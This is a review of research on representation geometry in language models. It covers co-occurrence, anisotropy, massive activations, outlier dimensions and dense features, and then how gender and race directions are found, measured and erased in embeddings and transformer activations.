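Excluding Qwen, where a numerical problem distorted the result, co-occurrence did only modestly better than ignoring other words. It closed about a third of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma. Differences between layers also mattered, because using the first layer's average attention at every layer lowered GPT-2's score to 0.561. Any single fixed table of links between words may therefore be too simple to describe a transformer.

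The comparison shows only that counts are a poor substitute for attention, not how much co-occurrence influences the model in total. All three predictions use trained embeddings and weights, which may already reflect word counts. This could be why the score is high even without any other words. A different way of counting might also do better, since attention heads use only earlier tokens and can reach much further back than five words.

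An average activation also leaves out everything that varies between passages. When the researchers replaced attention in the trained models with average attention and ran them on 60 samples of web text, the loss rose by 2.36 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The probability of the correct next token therefore fell, on average, to about a tenth of its original value. Much of what these models do depends on the particular passage, even though averages describe the typical position of each token well.

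### How often a fact must appear

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines facts about pairs of names, such as the instrument a musician plays or a country's largest city, rather than larger groups of words such as months and categories. It investigates how often the two names have to appear together before a model represents the relation in a simple way.

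Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns the activation for "Miles Davis" into a final activation that leads to "trumpet". The computation in between passes through many layers, but for some relations a linear formula approximates it well:

**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**,

where **s** is the musician's activation in a middle layer, **o** is the final activation, and W and **b** are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated W and **b** from eight examples per relation. They then used the formula to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. A relation's causality score is the proportion of such edits that succeed, so the test covers what the model does as well as what its vectors encode.

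They compared these scores with counts from the training text of three models. For the two OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often two of them appeared in the same training sequence. The average number of co-occurrences in a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The frequency of the first name alone correlated at 0.66 and that of the second at 0.59, so it matters that the names appear together.

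The scores were consistently high once the average count passed a threshold. The table gives the count above which the average causality score exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The smallest model needed the most examples, although three models are too few to establish a rule. Timing made little difference, since relations with enough co-occurrences already had high scores in the earliest OLMo checkpoints the researchers tested, which had seen 41 billion tokens.

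Some relations were represented linearly without reaching the threshold, and a model can also know facts without representing them linearly. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was 44%. Researchers who looked only for linear structure would underestimate what the model knows about rare pairs.

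Merullo and colleagues also used a model's representations to infer how often names occur in its training text. They trained a statistical model to estimate a name's count from how well the linear formula works for it and from the language model's accuracy and confidence. They then tested it on relations it had not seen. For the second name in a pair, such as "The Beatles" for John Lennon, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates from accuracy and confidence alone were much worse. When estimating how often both names occurred together, the method barely beat always guessing the average.

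The method partly carried over to another language model. When fitted on OLMo-7B, it estimated counts for GPT-J within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% from accuracy and confidence alone and 31% from guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

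The evidence for the hypothesis about dominant directions is indirect. The thresholds are raw counts of how often names appear together, whereas M* measures co-occurrence relative to chance. A relation can also have a good linear formula whether it accounts for much or little of the variance. Merullo and colleagues left out social associations because these don't have a single right answer to count. Language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

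## What do the largest directions in language models contain?

When researchers analyse only Gemma 2 2B's activations for the twelve months, the largest directions follow the calendar. But in activations for ordinary text, the largest directions have more to do with how transformers work than with what words mean, and concepts such as gender can account for only the remaining variation.

### A component that all vectors share

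In many language models, the vectors of two unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen tokens. A single coordinate can cause it. Suppose vectors have 768 coordinates, one of which is always 100, while the others vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The dot product of two such vectors is about 10,000 and the squared length of each is about 10,767, so their cosine similarity is about 0.93.

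Centring removes a constant like this, so the constant has no effect on the principal components. A coordinate that varies a lot still varies after centring, so it can become a dominant direction. Studies of anisotropy often treat constant offsets and high-variance coordinates together.

According to a summary in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word embeddings shared a large mean and a few top principal components, which reflected word frequency rather than meaning. Subtracting the mean and deleting those components made the embeddings more useful for other tasks. In 2019, Ethayarajh showed that activations in models such as BERT and GPT-2 are anisotropic across their layers. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

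Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect in four transformers to one to five coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(|**u**||**v**|), so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of the average similarity.

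When the top coordinate is removed from BERT's second-to-last layer, the similarities between the remaining representations explain only 5% of the variation in the original similarities, compared with 99.8% in word2vec. The theory that derives word2vec's directions from co-occurrence counts therefore includes nothing like BERT's dominant coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity had a less dominant effect on the predictions. They correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity.

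### How a few tokens produce most of the variance

In more recent models, a single direction can account for most of the variance in activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) subtracted the mean from middle-layer activations in ten models and measured the first principal component. It accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B, 78% in Gemma 2 2B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

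A few enormous values, called massive activations, cause the largest directions in language models. They appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and they help create attention sinks. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing when it has little to contribute. It can instead put most of its weight on a sink, often the first token, and so add almost nothing to the other tokens.

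A rare value can dominate the variance if it is large enough. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have 0. The variance along that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If all other directions together have a variance of 100, this coordinate accounts for 99% of the total, even though its value is 0 for 99 of every 100 tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B is close to this example. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each passage, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B it stayed at 99.7%, presumably because massive activations also occur later in the text. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

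A component this large can hide poor reconstruction of the other components. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on these activations, and the ones for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But everything outside the first component makes up only about 0.1% of the variance in that model, and the autoencoders failed to explain a third of that 0.1%.

An autoencoder learns directions called features, and the first component also distorted the search for the important ones. Delisle and Tan ranked the features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them, then tried to use some of the top 50 to change whether the model continued a sentence with "is" or "are". The success rate in Pythia 1.4B was 0%, and it rose to 32% when they left out features that partly lined up with the first component. The model had information about whether subjects were singular or plural,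 but the first component had obscured the directions that contained it.

In Qwen's middle layers, all directions other than the first component together hold at most about 0.1% of the variance, so a direction for a social pattern such as gender could not hold more than that unless it overlapped with the first component. If the first component is removed, the same direction might hold a large share of the remaining variance. A claim that gender does or doesn't have a dominant direction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated massive activations.

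*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes a similar problem with a measure of how alike a model's representations of different languages are. The measure first keeps only the components with the most variance. In the models that seemed to share the most between languages, this step kept just two components, even when the vectors had 5,120 coordinates. The discarded directions still contained the information about which language a text was in, so the models seemed to have merged their languages because the method had removed that information.

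### Is anisotropy a defect?

Researchers initially treated anisotropy as a defect. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that training a model to predict text, with one shared table for embeddings and unembeddings, can push its vectors into a narrow cone. Others attributed anisotropy to how training updates the vectors of rare tokens.

More recent work, reviewed by Bernas and colleagues, is less negative about anisotropy. Several popular measures of it are unreliable. Models also need clusters of similar words for classification, and these may be incompatible with vectors that spread evenly in all directions. In experiments by Rudman and Eickhoff, preserving or increasing anisotropy during training often improved results on other tasks.

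Researchers also disagree about whether anisotropy is unavoidable. Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that the attention mechanism itself produces it, while Machina and Mercer published a paper that year called *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*. The amount varies between models, and among six recent large models in *Kronecker Embeddings*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic.

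Part of the dispute comes from confusing anisotropy's effect on measurements of a model with its effect on the model itself. A large shared component makes cosine similarity misleading, but centring or standardizing the vectors does much to fix that. The training experiments suggest that anisotropy often doesn't make the model worse.

Bernas and colleagues connect anisotropy to word frequency in the training text. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of rarer tokens tended to move farther from their average positions during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency. In EuroBERT, whose developers balanced the training text across languages, the correlation was weaker, at −0.2 in one version and +0.1 in the other.

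The same researchers found that training concentrated on the dominant directions most strongly early on, and they suggest that later, smaller updates leave much of this geometry in place. They are also concerned that people who look at a model's dominant directions may mostly see syntax and word frequency rather than meaning.

### Coordinates that favour common words

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what large values do for a model's predictions. Outlier dimensions are coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs, whereas massive activations occur only at certain tokens, mostly in middle layers.

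Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and had them predict the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand coordinates. The researchers then set either the outliers or all the other coordinates to zero:

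| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

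Removing an equal number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outliers clearly make the model more likely to predict common words. With only its 24 outliers left, OLMo 2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. Such guesses are sometimes right, since "the" and "a" together were the correct answer 7.5% of the time. Without its outliers, Pythia 12B predicted common words less often, so its predictions included 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

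A token's score, the dot product of the last activation **h** and the token's unembedding **g**, splits into two sums:

score = Σ hᵢgᵢ (outliers) + Σ hᵢgᵢ (all other coordinates).

When Pythia 12B predicts "the", the 36 outlier coordinates add about 5 points to that word's score, about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. Adding 5 points multiplies a word's odds by e⁵, or about 150, relative to a word whose score the outliers don't change.

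The outliers add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words, but the model can still predict a rarer word when the other coordinates raise that word's score enough. Macocco and colleagues tested whether the outliers change sign when a common word would be wrong, using passages where Pythia correctly or incorrectly answered "States". The outliers still added about 5 points to the score of "the", and the model chose "States" because the other coordinates added even more to the score of that word.

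Pythia had one outlier coordinate after 500 training steps, although it already overused common words. It had 22 after 3,000 steps and 38 after 4,000, but removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a point. At step 64,000 it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy by more than five points. The model first learned to predict common words by other means and only later came to rely on these coordinates.

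Three models don't fit the pattern. OPT and Gemma hardly depended on their outliers. Stable LM did, but it didn't clearly favour any tokens when only its outliers were kept, and it predicted far fewer different tokens when they were removed. An earlier study by Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, whose predictions shifted toward common words when its extreme coordinates were removed. Macocco and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's design or to different criteria for outliers.

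These results are closer to Timkey and van Schijndel's than they seem. The outliers matter far more than random coordinates, but Pythia still gets 34.3% of the answers right without them, so they have less influence than their size suggests.

The results support only a limited version of the idea that frequent patterns get large directions, because they concern the frequency of single words, which M* largely removes, rather than their co-occurrence. An outlier is defined by its typical value rather than its variance, so one that is nearly constant belongs mostly to the mean vector and can be among the largest numbers in an activation without being a dominant direction.

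### Signals that are almost always on

A token's position in the text is also relevant to every prediction. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and ten principal components account for 99.8% of the variance among these vectors. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that some attention heads write position into the activations again, mostly in other directions. Between 0.2% and 18.8% of these heads' positional output lay along the original ten components. Removing the rewritten position information raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as control removals did. This increase is small in absolute terms, but it shows that the model uses position information outside the components where it is most prominent.

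Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked more broadly for always-active signals. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are active for few tokens, but some, called dense features, are active for more than 10%, and sometimes for half. The team showed that dense features reflect something in the model itself, although many researchers had suspected they were accidents of the autoencoder's training. After removing the directions of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations, they trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and it learned almost no dense features.

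Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's value cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to cover both ends of one line. Sun and colleagues identified six types:

| Type | What it tracks or does |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main topics is current |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token |
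| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
| First principal component | No clear meaning |

Context-binding features are hard to label because they can separate different topics in different texts. In one text, a pair of these features in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Pushing activations towards one end of such a pair often moved the model's continuation to the matching topic. A second language model could usually match these continuations to examples from the same text. For the pairs that steered best, it classified 2–5% of continuations as unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. If a direction's meaning depends on the text, looking at which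 words lie at its ends across a whole corpus may reveal nothing.

The entropy features lie near directions that the unembeddings almost ignore. They can still change the predictions, because the model rescales the last activation to a standard size before it computes the scores. Suppose the activation is (3, 0) and the unembeddings ignore the second coordinate. Scaled to length 1, the activation becomes (1, 0). If the second coordinate rises to 4, the scaled activation is (0.6, 0.8). All scores shrink by 40%, and so do the gaps between them, which makes the predictions less certain. A direction can therefore be large because it controls confidence, without favouring any particular word.

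A feature can be active on many tokens without having high variance. One pair of dense features lay mostly along the first principal component, but the others had little of their length in the top five. Gender is not among the six types, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and did not test for social patterns.

### Concepts in the small components

If grammar, position and word frequency take up the large directions, concepts might lie in the small ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this in *Concepts Whisper* (a revised version of *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*) on 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 concepts defined by word pairs: ten verb forms, six other grammatical contrasts, four language pairs, and seven contrasts in meaning, including male and female.

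They averaged the differences between the final activations of the paired words and compared each resulting direction with the principal components of the unembeddings. Their score, the Gini deviation, is negative if a direction lies disproportionately along small components.

All 17 models had negative scores. Fifteen more categories of word meaning, such as animals and their young, gave nearly the same result. A second measure is easier to picture. Going from the largest component down, it records how much of the variance the components have covered by the time they account for half of the concept's direction:

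| Model | Score | Halfway point, concepts | Halfway point, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.359 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.389 | 96% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.199 | 91% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.159 | 77% | 77% |
| OLMoE | −0.076 | 62% | 74% |
| Average of 17 | −0.282 | 93% | 76% |

The unembeddings themselves gave the opposite result. When Acharya and colleagues subtracted one word's unembedding from the other's in each concept pair, the differences lay more along large components. In four models, the concept pairs scored about +0.07 on average, compared with −0.10 for random token pairs.

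Park and colleagues' theory of the causal inner product would predict a contrast of this kind. In that theory, a concept's direction in the activations is C⁻¹ times its direction in the unembeddings, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the coordinate along each principal component by that component's variance. Suppose two components have variances of 9 and 1, and the concept's unembedding direction is (6, 1). The first component holds 90% of the variance and 97% of the direction's squared length. Dividing by the variances gives an activation direction of (0.67, 1), which has only 31% of its squared length along the first component and so lies mostly along the second.

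Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech in English sentences, using either the largest tenth of a model's components or the smallest tenth. The large components did better in six of eight models, but by only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 55.4% with the large components and 50.6% with the small ones. The small components did better in two Qwen 2.5 models and in both models that the researchers tested on Chinese. Classifiers that used all the components reached 78–86%, so neither group contains nearly all the information about grammar.

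The steering results are also mixed. The revised paper reports that pushing along the large components did more damage in four of five models, rather than three, after excluding pushes so strong that the model broke down. The researchers chose this cutoff after they had the results.

### How much does this refute?

Random directions also scored well below zero, so most of the average score is not specific to concepts. In 13 of 17 models, the concepts lay further towards the small components than random directions did, by an average of 0.082. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, OLMoE and the two Llama 3.2 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the halfway points for concepts and random directions were almost the same.

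Acharya and colleagues also found negative scores with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which answers the objection that subtracting one word from another might have cancelled the large components. But these scores also need to be compared with those of random directions. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175, so the probes add almost no evidence in that model.

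A more basic limitation is that the study ranks components by the unembeddings and not by the activations, which Acharya and colleagues acknowledge may reveal more. The choice matters for features such as the entropy features in Gemma 2 2B, because directions in which the unembeddings have almost no component account for a substantial part of the activations' size, as Sun and colleagues note.

The researchers also fed the models single words, which leaves out the context in which a model might connect a word such as "nurse" with "he" or "she". The main measure uses only the final layer, where the model is about to predict the next word. In a follow-up across layers, the average score was −0.009 for the embeddings, −0.171 after the first layer and −0.295 halfway through the model. The shift towards small components therefore begins early, but this analysis still ranks the components by the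 unembeddings.

The study is evidence against the assumption that an easily detected concept must lie along the largest components. It also gives researchers a reason to look beyond the first few components of the unembeddings when searching for gender or other social patterns in activations. It did not measure the variance in the activations, so it does not show that such patterns account for little of it.

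It also doesn't test whether more frequent patterns get larger directions than rarer ones. The directions for all 27 concepts could be small compared with those for position or massive activations and still differ in size according to how often the concepts appear in text. The unembedding results fit the hypothesis, since the concept contrasts lay more along large components than the differences between random pairs of words did.

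## Are gender and race dominant directions?

Acharya and colleagues found that 27 concepts, including male–female, lie disproportionately along the small components of language models' unembeddings. The best-known study of gender in word embeddings found gender in the first principal component of the differences between paired words, not of the words themselves, so the two results don't contradict each other.

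### The first component of ten differences

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They scaled every vector to length 1 and took the differences within ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John". The first principal component, which they called the gender direction, explained most of the variance in these differences. For ten random vectors, the share of variance explained fell gradually from one component to the next.

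The researchers subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two words. This places "she" and "he" at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, so a difference that recurs in every pair counts as variance. Applying PCA to the ten differences directly would normally subtract their mean, which would remove what they have in common.

Subtracting each pair's midpoint also removes most of the variation unrelated to gender. Among the invented vectors for "mother", "father", "actress" and "actor", the gender axis accounted for 1% of the variance. But "mother" minus "father" and "actress" minus "actor" are both (0, 2), so gender accounts for all of the variance within the pairs. The first component of a set of gender differences is bound to be related to gender, even if gender accounts for little of the variance across the whole vocabulary.

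The same study also compared the vectors of 327 occupation words with the gender direction. Their average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, was 0.08, whereas a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046. If the cosines follow a bell curve centred on zero, the gender direction accounts for roughly 1% of the vectors' squared length, three times the share of an average direction. Gender is therefore far from dominant in these vectors, even though many of the occupations have strong gender stereotypes.

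The gender direction reflects stereotypes. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" are the occupations furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" are those furthest towards "he". The occupations' positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. These positions didn't simply follow phrase counts. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual, but the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female". This fits the theory that a direction depends on the neighbours that many words share, and hardly at all on how often any one pair occurs together.

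Later studies repeated the method with similar results. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component held about 48% of the variance among gender differences in word embeddings, and the first five held nearly 80%. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to activations from four large language models. They averaged each word's activations over 6,000 sentences and used nine word pairs, leaving out "Mary" and "John". The first component held 32–42% of the variance, compared with the 11% it would hold if all nine components were equal.

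An and colleagues then checked whether this component carries gender in words that had no part in finding it. They trained classifiers to predict whether a first name is mostly female or mostly male, using 470 names:

| Model | Accuracy, full activation | First component only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
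| Phi 3.5 mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the models, a single number per name worked about as well as the full activation or better, presumably because a classifier with thousands of inputs overfits a few hundred names. This is good evidence that the models encode gender along the direction, but it doesn't show how much of the activations' total variance lies along it.

### The word-association test

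In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a different measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), they used it to show that embeddings trained on large public corpora reproduce biases known from the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words.

The test needs two sets of target words, such as female and male names, and two sets of attribute words, such as family and career words. The association of a target word *w* with attribute sets A and B is

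s(w, A, B) = average of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − average of cos(**w**, **b**) over B.

The score compares these associations between the two sets of targets. It indicates a stereotype if the female names are closer to the family words, relative to the career words, than the male names are. A permutation test randomly reassigns the target words to two sets and checks how often the score is at least as extreme as the original. With eight names of each gender, there are 12,870 ways to divide them.

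*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a similar test for race. Both European-American and African-American names were closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, but the gap was larger for European-American names. Caliskan and colleagues had also found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words.

Because the cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their unit-length versions, the association that WEAT computes for a target word equals **ŵ**·(**ā** − **b̄**), where **ŵ** is the word's vector scaled to length 1, and **ā** and **b̄** are the averages of the scaled vectors for the two sets of attribute words. This projects **ŵ** onto a difference of means, in this case the one between family and career words. A significant result shows that two groups of names differ along that direction, but the p-value, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't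 measure the direction's share of the variance.

When Kresin and colleagues removed the first gender component from three kinds of word embeddings, direct bias, the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction, fell almost to zero. WEAT scores changed slowly and irregularly, even as they removed more components. The formula also helps to explain this difference. Direct bias fell almost by definition, since they removed the direction it uses. WEAT uses a different direction, so names can still differ along it.

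### Is gender a single direction?

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing bias by deleting the gender direction from all words that are not gendered by definition. "Nurse" would then be equally close to "she" and "he", while "mother" and "father" would stay different.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the pattern remains after the gender direction is deleted. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "queen". After the deletion, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance split these words by their original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. The classifier was more accurate (96.5%) after a second method, which trains the embeddings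 to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate.

Deleting one direction barely changes most distances between words. Without the gender direction, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of what remains may reflect topic rather than stereotype. The most male-biased words include "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", which belong together because they are about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for other reasons. In either case, as Gonen and Goldberg concluded, a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from such words without using the gender direction.

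In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the remaining gender information. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, then repeats both steps on what is left. On GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds and to 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked differences instead, such as "she" minus "he", only lowered it to 80.7%. For BERT, an early transformer, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

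That conclusion depends on the method. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the word-embedding experiments and found that deleting a single direction, the difference between the means of the female and male words, worked as well against linear classifiers as the 10–15 rounds that INLP generally needs. INLP needs more rounds because it uses support vector machines, whose direction depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the groups. Deleting that direction can leave the groups' means far apart. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random deletions to their own method, they also got the other improvements to the embeddings that INLP had seemed to produce.

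*LEACE* (2023) turned this idea into an exact method that makes a property's covariance with every coordinate zero while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates.

Yet one deletion does not remove everything. In the earlier 60/40 set, where 60% of the female words and 40% of the male ones were about family, deleting the difference of means leaves each word with a position on a single line. In convenient units, the positions are:

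| Words like | Share of their gender | Position |
|---|---|---|
| father | 40% | −12 |
| mother | 60% | −8 |
| actor | 60% | 8 |
| actress | 40% | 12 |

The female and male words now both average zero, so a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each can do no better than chance. But a nonlinear classifier with cut-offs at −10, 0 and 10 would classify every word correctly. In the real experiments, small neural networks still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the single deletion.

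In the example, gender is still readable among the family words alone, since "father" is at −12 and "mother" at −8, and a single cut-off separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this problem in biographies, where gender might be unreadable in the full set but readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removal across a whole dataset from removal within each group relevant to a task.

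*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that hiding gender or race from nonlinear classifiers often requires removing a large subspace, which can make the vectors less useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting people's professions from BERT's vectors.

Whether gender is one direction thus depends on the classifier used to detect it. One direction can contain all the gender information that a linear probe could use across a whole set of words, while a nonlinear classifier can find gender in many more directions. Neither count measures how much of the variance gender accounts for.

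### Scores that depend on word frequency

In English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2023) that this imbalance matters in practice, although in theory it should not, because M* largely removes the effect of word frequency.

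The study defined a word's gender score as its average cosine similarity with eight female words minus its average with eight male words. In Wikipedia, word2vec and GloVe both gave common words a male score, and GloVe gave rare words a female one. To test whether this pattern was a real feature of the text, the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained new embeddings. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its associations, so any remaining bias must be an artifact. The same pattern appeared in the average over five shuffles.

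They compared this with a score based on PMI,

log [P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)],

which measures how much more likely word *x* is to appear near the female words than near the male ones. It showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies, even in the shuffled text. The PMI score has its own weakness, since it only reflects direct co-occurrence and misses associations through shared neighbours.

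Frequency also affects the dominant directions. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) applied PCA to word2vec vectors in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*. They found that the first two components both followed word frequency, even more clearly for shuffled text than for the original. Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first two components of word2vec corresponded to biography and government.

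The choice of words probably explains part of the difference. Karkada and colleagues used the vectors of a 10,000-word vocabulary, while this analysis took 100 words from each frequency band. More than half of the words in a Wikipedia vocabulary of 222,144 occur fewer than about 320 times. Taking the same number of words from each band therefore gives common words far more weight than they have in the vocabulary, which enlarges any frequency direction.

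Word2vec's training target may also contribute. With five fake neighbours per real one, the best dot product for words that co-occur at the chance level is −log 5. In shuffled text, training would then push all words in the same direction, and common words would move fastest because they get the most updates. But the effect also appeared with one fake neighbour, where the best dot product is zero, so this can't be the whole explanation.

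Word frequency can distort bias scores. When the researchers deleted sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences of the word were left, GloVe scored words such as "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess". Scores for "African" against "European" and for "rich" against "poor" were similarly unstable.

Measurements of racial bias are especially vulnerable to this problem because names differ in frequency between racial groups. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) used WEAT to compare text from different regions. The embeddings tended to place frequent words near positive ones and rare words near negative ones. Black names are rarer on social media where fewer Black Americans live, so those regions seemed more biased, and the study concludes that the anti-Black bias it measured was entirely an artifact of word frequency. A WEAT score without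 a frequency control is therefore weak evidence of racial stereotypes, though embeddings may still contain them.

Word frequency can also distort the gender direction. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) tests whether removing each of the top components of a set of word vectors makes the usual gender deletion more effective. It then removes the component that helps most before deleting the gender direction.

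### Gender and race inside language models

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT on 508 books and tested it on sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). A linear classifier distinguished activations of female words from those of male words with about 92% accuracy. Although transformers can adjust a word's vector to its context, the activation for "plumber" often stayed on the male side of the direction the classifier learned, even when the sentence was about a woman.

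The best single coordinate of the 768 gave 77% accuracy, and leaving it out hardly affected a classifier that used the others. This shows only that the model has no single gender coordinate, though Klein and colleagues take it as support for the view that gender occupies many directions. A single direction draws on many coordinates if it is at an angle to the axes, and the classifier with 92% accuracy uses just one direction.

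*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B encoded the gender of the name signed on a prompt, but the name had no effect on the model's answers. A probe could identify the name's gender from the activations with up to 71.7% accuracy. Gender-associated ways of writing were much easier to detect in the activations, and they did change the answers.

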